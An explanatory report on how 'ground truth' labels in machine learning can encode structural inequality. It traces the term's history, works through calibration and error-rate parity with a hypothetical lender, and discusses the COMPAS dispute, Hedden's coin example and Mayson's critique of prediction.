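# Ground truth in machine learning when the labels reflect structural inequality

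## What ground truth means in supervised learning

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. A label is the value recorded for a case, such as "spam" for an email, "malignant" for a scan or "repaid" for a loan. Lenders, employers and courts use supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that depends on such labels, to estimate who will repay, do a job well or reoffend. In these uses the labels describe people, and they come from records made in a society that treats groups of people unequally. Some of these records are wrong, and more often for one group than for another, while others accurately describe outcomes that injustice helped to cause. In both cases it is hard to say what a model has got right when it reproduces its labels, or what it would mean to call the model biased.

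### From field surveys to datasets

Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traces a loose sense of "ground truth", meaning a fundamental truth, to a poem of 1833, and finds the technical sense in American military intelligence papers of early 1964 on aerial reconnaissance. A footnote in one of those papers defines ground truth as determining the "actual state of terrestrial surface environment" in support of airborne sensors. Another paper from the same weeks applies the term broadly, including to 24 hours of weather reports, flash photographs of the target and airport logs. By 1965, civilian researchers were using the term in print. They worked in remote sensing, which measures reflected light or heat from an aircraft or satellite. Somebody then visits the site to see what is there, and analysts use those observations to calibrate and check the remote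 measurements.

Remote sensing researchers knew that their ground measurements could be wrong. Hoffer (1971) reported in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* that the term had already fallen out of favour, partly because collection errors had sometimes made the "ground truth" false. Hoffer preferred "surface observations". Timing alone could spoil these observations, and in studies of water temperature a two-hour gap between the surface reading and the overflight was critical.

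By 1978, the term had entered what is recognisably machine learning. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach* (Joyce, 1978), a NASA manual, describes a land survey of Mississippi. Field workers chose sites of about 16 hectares whose cover they knew, such as a soybean field, and analysts used satellite readings of those sites to "train" a computer to "recognize" the same cover elsewhere. The labels depended on conventions as well as site visits. For example, a forest counted as pine if pines made up at least 75 percent of the upper canopy, so a site labelled "pine forest" could be nearly a quarter hardwood.

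By 2021, most of the literature that used the term "ground truth" was outside remote sensing. Woodhouse counted about 6,000 remote-sensing articles with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and some 22,000 in computer science and engineering. Its meaning had loosened as it spread. *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)* (Kang, 2023), a study of software that analyses voices, defines ground truth as "what is assumed to be true by the system". *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) says the term commonly refers to datasets that researchers regard as holding the true values of a concept, and goes on to argue that people construct every ground truth. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) finds that some researchers use the term for the best available measure of something in the world, and others for whatever the labellers happened to label.

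The difference matters because someone can visit a soybean field to check what is growing there, but nobody can inspect whether an employee is "good" or an applicant "creditworthy". Woodhouse suggests reading "ground truth" as a colloquial name for what measurement theory calls the accepted reference value, the value people agree to compare against when they cannot know the true one exactly. This reading fits machine learning well because it leaves open how good the reference is.

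### How a model learns from labels

Supervised learning starts from examples that each pair an input x, the known features of a case, with a label Y. For a loan, x might contain the borrower's income and credit history, and Y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise. A model is a function f that takes x and returns a prediction f(x), usually written Ŷ. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. Squared loss, for instance, is the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. A prediction of 0.9 has a squared loss of 0.01 if the label is 1, and 0.81 if the label is 0.

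Training means looking for the function with the lowest average loss. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a graduate textbook, write the average over n examples as

R(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

and call it the empirical risk. The formula contains inputs, predictions and labels. It has no term for the facts that the labels are meant to record.

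The perceptron, one of the first learning algorithms, shows how labels guide training. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it in 1957. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, predicting class +1 if the total is positive and class −1 if it is negative. In Hardt and Recht's version, training picks examples at random. Whenever an example's total is on the wrong side of zero for its label, or too close to zero, the algorithm adds the label y times the features x to the weights. The label therefore sets the direction of the correction. If a clerk typed −1 where +1 belonged, any correction on that example moves the weights just as far in the wrong direction.

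A model can have a low average loss on its training examples and still do poorly on new cases. Developers therefore hold some examples back as a test set, train the model on the rest, and score it on the test set. This practice became standard in the late 1980s. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, notes that TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech first released in 1988, came divided into training and test parts. Netflix later kept about three million film ratings secret to judge a contest on predicting viewers' tastes. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls dividing the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Public datasets with shared test sets have become the dominant way to evaluate models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

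### The same labels teach and examine

Training and test labels usually come from the same process. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, describes how computer scientists build an algorithm with one part of the outputs that human labellers have annotated and evaluate it on the rest. Testing on held-out examples can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the labelling, because the test labels contain the same mistake.

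Suppose Joyce's field workers had mistaken every young pine plantation for brushland, and that young pine covers 100 of the 1,000 map cells set aside for testing. A program that learns this error labels those 100 cells brushland, classifies the other 900 correctly, and scores 100 percent. A second program classifies all 1,000 cells correctly and scores 90 percent. A developer who sees only the scores will choose the less accurate program.

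Random labeling errors do less damage than systematic ones because they give a model no consistent pattern to learn. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, reserve the term "label bias" for systematic errors that differ between groups and appear in both training and test labels. They cite earlier findings that models withstand random label noise but are sensitive to even modest label bias. One of their examples of segmentation, the outlining of objects in images, comes from dermatology. When a photograph has low contrast, as it can for some skin tones, annotators tend to outline a lesion too tightly or too loosely. If the test labels are also too loose, a model that has learned to draw loose outlines is scored as correct.

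Researchers often assume that test labels are correct because they come from the same distribution as the training labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* calls this a fallacy. The same problem occurs with ground data in remote sensing. Giles Foody's *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) simulated realistic surveys and found that errors in the reference set can make a classifier's apparent accuracy differ greatly from its real accuracy. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) says that a score may therefore measure agreement with the labelling process more than predictive validity.

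### The target, the label and the prediction

The developer wants to know the target of interest, Y*. The dataset holds the label, Y, and the model returns the prediction, Ŷ. An accuracy score compares Ŷ with Y but does not measure how close either is to Y*.

In criminal justice, for example, a court may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime (Y*), but the data record whether the police arrested the defendant again (Y). The model's risk estimate is Ŷ. Hardt and Recht point out that crime is found only where policing takes place, so a measure of reoffending depends on where the police go and how they act. Two people who behave the same way can therefore get different labels. A recorded outcome that stands in for an unobserved target is called a proxy label. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives a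 medical example, in which a patient's costs stand in for the patient's health.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on algorithms that support human decisions, examines systematic differences between the outcomes people care about and the proxy labels in their data. Developers who cannot observe Y* commonly pick a reasonable proxy and evaluate the model as if the proxy were Y*. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) calls this practice brittle because the result can depend heavily on which proxy the developer chose, and nobody knows what level of performance on a proxy is good enough.

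In some applications, it is doubtful that there is a Y* to measure. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of creditworthiness. Lenders created the concept so that they could extend credit profitably, and people do not have it in the way they have a fever. The chapter also explains why the label deserves more scrutiny than the inputs. The model is trained to predict the label, so a biased definition of the target is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to what the developer meant to predict, whereas a flawed input need not distort them.

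### Where labels come from

How far Y may be from Y* depends a good deal on who or what produced the label. Even labels from instruments, which seem the safest source, can be wrong. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars in which a crater counted as fresh only if the archive held one image of the site without the crater and a later image with it. Some fresh craters were probably labelled as not fresh because no camera had passed over at the right time.

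Recorded outcomes, such as a loan repaid, a patient readmitted or a defendant arrested again, come from administrative files. The event may be clear, but what it represents is in doubt.

Some labels are past human decisions, so they record someone's judgment. *Introduction* discusses a public contest for software that scores student essays, in which entrants had to match human graders' marks. Studies have found that graders sometimes mark with prejudice, and a program that matches such marks perfectly will reproduce the prejudice.

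Developers turn to expert judgement when a task needs specialist knowledge. A widely used dataset on mushrooms took its labels, "edible" and "poisonous", from a field guide. The dataset's maker labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous", which is a sensible precaution for foragers. Högberg and colleagues note that the dataset does not record which species these were, so later users have treated them as known to be poisonous.

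For tasks that need only common knowledge, developers often pay a crowd of workers to label the data. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that shaped computer vision research in the 2010s. Search engines and photo sites returned candidate images for each category, and workers decided whether each image belonged in it.

### Structural inequality, and an example from lending

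Labels that describe people also reflect those people's history. Structural inequality means lasting differences in groups' prospects that institutions and accumulated disadvantage produce, whether or not any decision-maker is prejudiced. The idea owes most to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. She argued that many people and institutions, most of them following accepted rules for ordinary reasons, can together narrow the options of some groups while widening those of others. The injustice lies in the combined effect, and there may be no single wrongdoer.

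*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) mentions models that deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants because the training data encode historical redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. Parents who could not get a mortgage had no house to leave to their children. Those children now apply for loans with less wealth, though the officer who reads their applications may bear them no ill will.

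From here on, this report uses a hypothetical lender as its running example. The lender has records on 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, all of whom received loans. Each person's label is 1 if they repaid the loan and 0 if they did not.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a loan | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Label "repaid" | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Label "not repaid" | 200 | 400 | 600 |
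| Base rate of "repaid" | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the positive label, differs by 20 percentage points between the two groups. The file doesn't include anyone the lender turned away.

Suppose the lender trains a model with squared loss, and the only available feature is the group. *Classification*, another chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, states that the score with the lowest expected squared loss is the frequency of the positive label among people with the same features. Here that means 0.8 for everyone in A and 0.6 for everyone in B, with an average loss of 0.20. Giving all 2,000 people the same score of 0.7 raises the average loss to 0.21. The difference is small, but minimising the loss will always lead to the pair of scores that reproduces the gap.

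Removing group membership from the data may not change this, since many features that each correlate only weakly with it can together reveal it. The reason for the gap also doesn't affect the calculation. The same counts would appear if the lender had misrecorded payments in group B or if the groups really did repay at different rates, whether or not earlier injustice caused the difference.

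## Why bias is usually measured as deviation from the labels

A model that scores everyone in group A at 0.8 and everyone in group B at 0.6 fits the lender's records as closely as it can. Whether it is also biased depends on what the scores should match, and most tests of machine learning models compare them with the labels. This practice comes partly from statistics and partly from the ordinary meaning of "bias", and it persists partly because developers seldom have anything else to compare a model with.

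### Bias as departure from a standard

An estimator is a procedure for working out an unknown quantity from data. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, give the usual definition of its statistical bias:

bias = E[θ̂] − θ

Here θ is the true value, θ̂ is the estimate, and E[θ̂] is the average estimate over all samples the procedure might draw.

Suppose the lender estimates the repayment rate in group B by drawing 100 of the group's 1,000 files at random. One draw might contain 57 files labelled "repaid" and another 64. The average over all possible draws is 60, which matches the records, so the bias is zero. If clerks had entered some repaid loans as unpaid, the same procedure would still be an unbiased estimate of the labelled rate, but it would underestimate how many people really repaid, which is what the lender wants to know. The Gradient's *What does it really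 mean for an algorithm to be biased?* makes this point with the SAT, the American college admissions test. An SAT score is an unbiased measurement of how well someone takes the SAT, and can be biased only as a measurement of something else, such as how well that person will do at college.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) argues in *Bias* that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, a view broad enough to cover judges, referees and coins. On this account, a referee who favours the home team is biased, but one who makes random mistakes is only incompetent. The norm can be moral, practical or about what someone ought to believe. Johnson (2024) notes in *Varieties of Bias* that this helps explain why people so often disagree about what is biased, since they may have different norms in mind.

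One objection to Kelly's account is that someone who always mispronounces a word departs systematically from a standard, yet few people would call that a bias. Kelly replies that the aim is to capture the important notion in the area, not every use of the word. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* raises an objection that bears more directly on machine learning. People once believed, on the evidence they had, that the sun goes round the earth. The reviewer takes Kelly to count such beliefs as biased because they depart from the truth, and answers that people who follow misleading evidence are mistaken but not biased. A model trained on wrong labels is in much the same position. It is biased if the norm is accuracy, but not if the norm is fitting the evidence.

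Johnson defends a rival account in which bias is whatever lets a mind or machine settle on one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Every learning algorithm needs assumptions that do this in order to predict new cases, so calling a model biased in this sense is not in itself a criticism.

Kelly's definition and the statistical one both require a standard, but neither specifies where to find it. In practice, developers take it from the dataset, using the labels Y in place of the true value θ in the formula.

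### Three measures and what they compare

The practice is older than machine learning. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the 1960s, when psychometricians began to study the fairness of educational tests by looking at how well the tests predicted performance at school or work. It has persisted partly because it is convenient. *The Fairness Field Guide* notes that statistical measures of fairness are relatively simple to compute and usually require no assumptions about how the data are distributed.

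Three of these measures recur throughout the debate. In the formulas below, G is the group, S is the model's score and Ŷ is the decision, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) is the share of people in group A with the label "not repaid" who are approved.

Error-rate parity requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

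P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

For the lender, a false positive means lending to someone labelled "not repaid", and a false negative means refusing someone labelled "repaid".

Calibration requires a score to go with the same outcome in each group. For every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

A stricter version also requires both sides to equal s, so that 90 percent of the people who score 0.9 repay.

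Statistical parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The label Y appears in the formulas for error-rate parity and calibration, but not in the one for statistical parity. Some legal scholars use the term "bias-preserving" for measures that take the labelled status quo as their baseline. Statistical parity has less support in risk assessment. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime, and leaves it out of the analysis.

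### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose the lender tests a new model on its 2,000 past borrowers. The model gives each person a score of 0.9 or 0.4, and the lender would approve only those who score 0.9.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 (approve) | 800, of whom 720 repaid | 400, of whom 360 repaid |
| Score 0.4 (refuse) | 200, of whom 80 repaid | 600, of whom 240 repaid |
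| False positive rate | 80 of 200 = 40% | 40 of 400 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 80 of 800 = 10% | 240 of 600 = 40% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated. In both groups, 90 percent of the people who scored 0.9 repaid, as did 40 percent of those who scored 0.4. Yet among people who repaid, those in group B are four times as likely to be refused as those in group A.

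Better engineering cannot remove the conflict unless it makes the model perfect. Chouldechova shows why with an identity that links the error rates to the base rate p and to the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved people who repay:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the label "repaid", and the lender approves (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the number of approved people who did not repay. Dividing the result by the (1 − p)N people labelled "not repaid" gives the false positive rate. The first factor, p / (1 − p), is 4 for group A and 1.5 for group B. So if PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ, unless PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero.

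Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves, which needs no cut-off. They require strict calibration in each group. They also require people labelled 1 to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people labelled 0. Call these averages u and v. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people labelled 1, so the average score equals the base rate:

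p × u + (1 − p) × v = p

Solving for p gives p = v / (1 − u + v). If u and v are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The exception is u = 1 and v = 0, when the model predicts every case perfectly and the denominator is zero. All the conditions can therefore hold together only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only when one of those two cases approximately holds.

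*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) treats calibration as central and rejects error-rate parity as a criterion for risk scores. It proposes checking instead whether scores rank people equally well within each group. The lender's model passes that test. In both groups, a randomly chosen person who repaid has a 75 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. The 240 people in group B who repaid and would now get no loan could still object, but their complaint relies on the same labels as the paper's rejection of error-rate parity.

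### The COMPAS dispute

A public dispute in 2016 made this conflict famous. COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10, and officials in many American states and localities use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. For *Machine Bias*, reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for over 7,000 people whom police had arrested there in 2013 or 2014. They then looked up which of these people faced new charges within two years.

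Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the tool had similar accuracy for white and black defendants, with 59 and 63 percent of predictions correct, respectively. But it more often overestimated risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among people who faced no new charge, 44.9 percent of black defendants had a higher-risk rating, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did face a new charge, 47.7 percent of white defendants had a lower-risk rating, compared with 28.0 percent of black defendants.

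Defenders of COMPAS chose other measures. According to Chouldechova, Flores and colleagues replied that the scores were calibrated, and Northpointe replied that the tool had predictive parity, meaning that defendants rated high risk reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Chouldechova analyzed data on 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were approximately right, but that error rates were unequal across the range of possible cut-offs, including the higher one that some critics of ProPublica preferred. In these data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years, so an imperfect tool with predictive parity had to produce unequal error rates.

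The two sides disagreed about which measure mattered, but both scored COMPAS against recorded rearrest. ProPublica counted new charges, which it called "the same benchmark used by the creators of the algorithm." Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism as future arrest, and put "correct" in quotation marks when they call the labels the correct answer. Edenberg and Wood question whether the labels are correct, arguing that heavier policing and racial profiling partly explain why black men are rearrested more often. How far arrests misstate offending is an empirical question that researchers cannot answer with error rates or calibration, because both use the arrest record as the standard.

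### A model that copies its labels perfectly

Kleinberg and colleagues' exception for perfect prediction lets us set the model's own errors aside. Suppose the lender had a model that reproduced its records exactly, scoring everyone labelled "repaid" as 1 and everyone else as 0. No real model does this, but if one did, anything still wrong would have to come from the labels or from how the lender uses them.

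| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| Share labelled "repaid" among those scored 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Share labelled "repaid" among those scored 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Approved | 80% | 60% |

The model has error-rate parity and perfect calibration, so it is unbiased by either measure. It still approves 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B. Statistical parity measures this gap but doesn't identify its cause, and at least three different histories are consistent with the same figures.

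(a) The records are right, and injustice did not cause the gap. Perhaps a flood closed the main employer in the town where most of group B lives. As a result, 400 people in B could not repay, and the model correctly identifies all of them.

(b) The records are wrong. In group B 800 people repaid, just as in group A, but the lender's system lost the payment records of 200 of them. The model then refuses 200 people who really defaulted and 200 who repaid. It wrongly refuses 25 percent of the people in group B who repaid and none of those in group A.

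(c) The records are right, but past discrimination produced the gap. Redlining, for instance, kept the parents of people in group B from getting mortgages. People in B now have lower savings, and 400 of them really did default.

History (b) is a case of label bias, which is systematic error in the labels that differs between groups. Mitchell and colleagues give a real example from credit. Some repayment records cover only loans from formal banks, while immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so the records can understate how reliably their members repay. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) gives another example from schools. Black and Latino children in the United States are more likely than white children to be suspended for similar behaviour, so a dataset that used suspensions to label misbehaviour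 would have label bias.

As with the mislabelled pine plantations, the labels in (b) would count against an accurate model. If a model approved all 800 real repayers in group B, 200 of them would be labelled as defaulters. Its measured false positive rate would be 50 percent in B and zero in A. An auditor who trusted the labels would find the copy unbiased and the accurate model biased.

History (c) is a case of unequal ground truth, meaning a real, correctly recorded difference between groups in the outcome the model predicts. Strictly, the term also covers (a), but the difference is controversial only when injustice helped to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* similarly separates measurement error from "accurate data about an unjust world". The lender could in principle find 200 missing payments in (b), but no payments are missing in (c), and if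 the lender approved 200 more people from group B, it would be lending to 200 people who went on to default.

The usual measures are poor at telling these situations apart, as Hinnefeld and Mammo found when they added biases of known size to a dataset. They had scores estimating how likely each of about 130,000 people in the United States was to sign up for a state agency's services. To create label bias, they gave white people a positive label at a score of 0.3 and black people only at 0.7, instead of using 0.5 for both. In some versions of the data, they also over-sampled white people with high scores. They then trained a model on each version and applied six fairness measures.

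When the two groups started with equal base rates, most of the measures ranked the versions sensibly. But in the original data, about 54 percent of white people and 12 percent of black people had positive labels at the common threshold. All six measures then showed substantial bias even in the version with no planted bias, and most hardly changed when the researchers added label bias. The experiment used a single dataset, and its "ground truth" was the output of an earlier model, but the problem is general. To choose a suitable measure, a developer needs to know whether the difference in base rates is real, and cannot learn this from the measure itself.

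### Statistical and societal bias

Mitchell and colleagues offer the best-known terms for distinguishing the sources of bias, dividing "biased data" into statistical bias and societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, and can come from unrepresentative samples or faulty measurement. Societal bias occurs when data accurately describe a world that contains objectionable social structures. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) describes societal bias as a gap between the observable world and the "arguable ideal world" that would exist without illegitimate discrimination.

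In these terms, label bias is a form of statistical bias, while the gap that past discrimination produced in history (c) is societal bias. The two can overlap, as when racist policing makes arrest records a bad measure of crime. To separate them, Mitchell and colleagues imagine measuring crime perfectly. The data would then be statistically unbiased but still biased in the normative sense, because crime rates also reflect societal bias, including decisions about what counts as a crime.

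Both kinds fit Kelly's definition, but their standards differ. The standard for statistical bias is a fact, even if nobody has recorded it, whereas the standard for societal bias is a view about how society ought to be. This makes an accusation of societal bias much easier to dispute. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* discusses a bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on those because of discrimination in schooling, housing and work. The paper argues that calling this algorithm biased presupposes an egalitarian theory of justice and the idea that anyone who contributes to an unjust outcome acts wrongly. It concludes that because reasonable people reject both ideas, regulators and activists should not impose them on others by calling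 such algorithms biased. The argument limits what people may demand of the bank, but does not show that the disparity is just.

Edenberg and Wood accept that it helps to specify which bias someone means, but they object to treating the word as a neutral name for any deviation from a standard. Every model deviates from some standard, so bias in that sense can never be eliminated, and people who resist change can dismiss the public's demand for unbiased algorithms as naive. They argue that the public usually wants an end to prejudice and injustice. They admit that talk of justice brings its own endless disputes over definitions, but they think people agree about many clear cases of harm. The sociologist Mike Zajko has also criticised the word "bias" for framing inequality too narrowly.

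Another response is to handle the two biases at different stages of a decision. According to *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), whoever builds the prediction model should remove statistical bias but leave societal bias in, so that its predictions accurately reflect existing inequality. Whoever sets the rule for distributing loans can then correct for that inequality. For the lender, this would mean finding the 200 lost payments in history (b), and in history (c) keeping the model but changing who gets a loan or on what terms. The proposal works only if the person setting the rule wants to make that correction, and the paper describes this person as "(hopefully) benevolent".

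## The view that recorded outcomes are the right standard for prediction

The proposal to leave inequality in the predictions and correct for it in the decisions is one version of a broader view, that a predictor should be judged by how well its forecasts match what happens. People who hold this view would address injustice through lending terms, public services and government spending. Most accept that the outcomes may be unjust but think altering the forecast is a poor way to respond.

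### Why a decision needs the actual risk

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from a single decision about one person. Let r be the probability that the outcome occurs. Let v(1) be the net benefit of acting if it does, and v(0) the net benefit of acting if it does not, which is usually negative. Acting is worthwhile on average when

r × v(1) + (1 − r) × v(0) > 0

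or, rearranged, when r is above the threshold

t = −v(0) / [v(1) − v(0)]

If the lender earns $200 when a borrower repays and loses $600 when a borrower defaults, the threshold t is 600 / 800, or 0.75. Comparing r with t works only if r is the person's actual chance of repaying.

The simple model uses only group membership, scoring everyone in A at 0.8 and everyone in B at 0.6. At those rates, a loan earns $40 on average in group A and loses $120 in group B. If both scores are replaced with 0.7 to make the groups look alike, every loan appears to lose $40 on average, so the lender refuses all 2,000 people. Group A loses loans that would have made money, and group B still gets none.

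Lenders and borrowers can have opposing interests, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues also use a medical example without that conflict. In survey data on about 15,000 American adults, 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans had diabetes. One recommendation is to screen anyone whose risk is at least 1.5 percent, which would mean screening 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. Achieving statistical parity by screening 75 percent of each group would require a threshold of 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and 1 percent for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans at low risk would take a needless one. Equalizing false positive rates would also require separate thresholds and cause similar harm, since the 1.5 percent threshold screens 79 percent of Asian Americans without diabetes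 and 67 percent of white Americans without it. The researchers prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, the policy that is best for each individual violates both statistical parity and equal false positive rates.

Hiding group membership from the model can also do harm. Asian Americans have more diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. A model that omits race therefore gives the same score of 1.5 percent to white patients whose real risk is about 1 percent and Asian patients whose real risk is about 3 percent. COMPAS does not take sex into account, and in Broward County about 55 percent of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with 65 percent of men. A judge who treats women and men with that score alike is therefore stricter with women relative to their risk.

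### What an adjusted forecast hides

An accurate forecast is also useful to people who want to reduce the gap. Suppose redlining caused group B's lower repayment rate, and a government offers to cover the lender's expected losses on loans to that group. The government would pay $120 a loan, or $120,000 for 1,000 loans, if it used the accurate score of 0.6. If it used the adjusted score of 0.7, it would pay only $40 a loan, which would leave the lender $80,000 short, and the lender would probably stop lending to the group.

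Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, treat discrimination as a problem of attributing gaps to their sources. A gap in hiring or admissions might come from the outcome the developer chose, the inputs, the training procedure, or real differences between the groups. They note that the average net worth of black households in the United States is about a seventh of that of white households, and that it would be remarkable if differences like this did not affect children's outcomes. A well-calibrated model will then give the groups different predictions. In their view, such differences do not by themselves prove discrimination, although discrimination may have produced them.

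They argue that the sources of a gap are easier to find in an algorithm than in a human decision, if the algorithm's owner has to keep the data and allow tests. An investigator can change one feature of an application and see whether the score changes. The model can also quantify a trade-off. If admitting more minority students would lower a college's first-year grades because their schools had less money, the college can see how large the drop would be and must decide how much of a drop to accept.

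Predicting recorded outcomes accurately sometimes corrects for prejudice too. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, a model trained with data on each applicant's race can learn that these students earn better college grades than their letters suggest. The model cannot make this adjustment without data on race.

### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues against the rival criteria. He reasons that if a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, then fairness does not require that criterion. Real predictors are too controversial to serve as the test case, so he uses an invented one.

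Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method can be expected to do better. In the table, a positive is a coin that lands heads, and the coins land heads at exactly the rates on their labels.

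| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 of 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Heads among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Average score of those who land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |

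The predictor satisfies calibration but violates the other ten criteria that Hedden lists, including error-rate parity and statistical parity. The criteria conflict because people in room A have chances far from 0.5 and people in room B have chances close to it. Error rates depend on how many people are near the cut-off, even when the cut-off is the same for everyone. The two rooms have equal base rates, so the conflict does not depend on one group having more positives than the other.

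Hedden's example also works with real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, in place of random coins. If people are assigned to the two rooms at random, any calibrated predictor of that behaviour can violate the same ten criteria without treating anyone unfairly because of their room, even if injustice shaped the features it uses.

Hedden acknowledges that the coin example has a narrow purpose. Rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land, whereas race affects people's circumstances and behaviour. A violated criterion can still be evidence of unfairness, so the example does not show that COMPAS or any particular lender is fair.

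A calibrated score can still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a bank that scores applicants only by ZIP code. Black applicants tend to live where defaults are common, but Black and white applicants in the same ZIP code default equally often, so the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to refuse nearly every Black applicant, including many it would have approved if it had looked at their incomes. An advocate of accuracy therefore has to ask for both calibration and good use of the available information.

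### Mayson on prediction itself

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson accepts much of this case but finds it far less reassuring. She argues that the inequality comes from prediction itself, which she compares to a mirror held up to the past. Anyone who makes a prediction assumes that earlier patterns will continue unless someone intervenes. If police arrested black people more often than white people in the past, an accurate forecast of arrest will be higher for black people. A judge who relies on experience makes the same kind of projection, but less precisely.

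This is why she doubts the three usual remedies. One is to remove inputs that correlate with race. But if the predicted event correlates with race, anything that predicts it well will too, so removing those inputs ruins the forecast. Another is to return to human judgement, but judges also rely on criminal records, and their reasoning is harder to inspect.

The third remedy is to equalise error rates or the share of each group rated high risk. If arrests misstate offending, this would require knowing by how much, and hardly anyone does. If offending rates do differ, equal error rates would probably require different thresholds. A tool might rate white defendants high risk if their chance of reoffending is at least 15 percent, and black defendants only if it is at least 25 percent, so a defendant with a 20 percent chance would be rated high risk only if white. The adjustment could also hurt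 the people it is meant to help. If a tool misses half of all reoffending in each group, it misses more crimes in the group with more reoffending, and most victims are of the same race as the offender.

Mayson thinks officials have no basis for predicting serious crime if no data fairly represent it, and that they should not predict "any arrest" as an easier-to-measure substitute. Where the data are good enough, she wants officials to change how they respond to risk. A probability of future crime cannot justify punishment the way blame for a past act can, and high crime risk is largely a product of poverty and segregation. She therefore favors support by default, and detention for the few people who pose an acute threat.

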